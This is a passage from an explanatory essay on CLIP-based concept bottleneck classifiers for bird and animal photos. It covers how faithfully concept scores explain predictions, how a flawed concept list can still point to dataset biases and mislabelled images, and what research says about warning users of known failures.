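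Both changes go in the expected direction, and the second is what a user who suspects a background bias would try. But the gain is only six to nine photographs, and the best accuracy was 59.3 percent, where guessing gives 50. The model also got its classes from two text prompts and was not trained on the biased photographs, so its low starting accuracy may reflect the vague terms "waterbird" and "landbird" as much as any reliance on backgrounds.

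In a second test with ten ordinary classes, the experimenters set the five concepts related to each image's class to zero. Accuracy fell by about 20 points, from 96.8 to 76.0 percent in one model. Because the model still classified about three quarters of the images correctly without those five concepts, a user who sees only them does not see everything the prediction depends on.

### What a flawed list is still good for

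An explanation can suggest what to investigate even when it doesn't reliably show the reason for a prediction. When "white enclosure" was among the main concepts for the polar bear, it suggested that many of the training photographs came from zoos. Anyone can test that by sorting the photographs by background and comparing the accuracy on zoo bears and wild bears. The test works even if the concept score was unfaithful, because the conclusion is based on the photographs.

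The same approach can uncover errors in the data. If "yellow legs" has a low score on a photograph labelled as a California gull, the label may be wrong, the legs may be hidden, or CLIP may have failed. A person who looks at the photograph can often tell which. A list with many false phrases produces more false leads, which waste time but do little damage as long as someone checks them.

A builder can attach the test results to the explanation, for example by noting that the "yellow legs" score does not change when the legs are hidden. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that telling people about a system's known failures improved their joint accuracy with it. People overrode the system more often where it was known to fail and relied on it more elsewhere. The increase in reliance was the more consistent effect, so if some warnings are missing,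 people could trust the concepts without warnings too much. A builder can also ask people to identify the bird before they see the model's answer, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* reports as a simple way to improve joint decisions. Nobody appears to have tried either precaution with a CLIP-based bottleneck.
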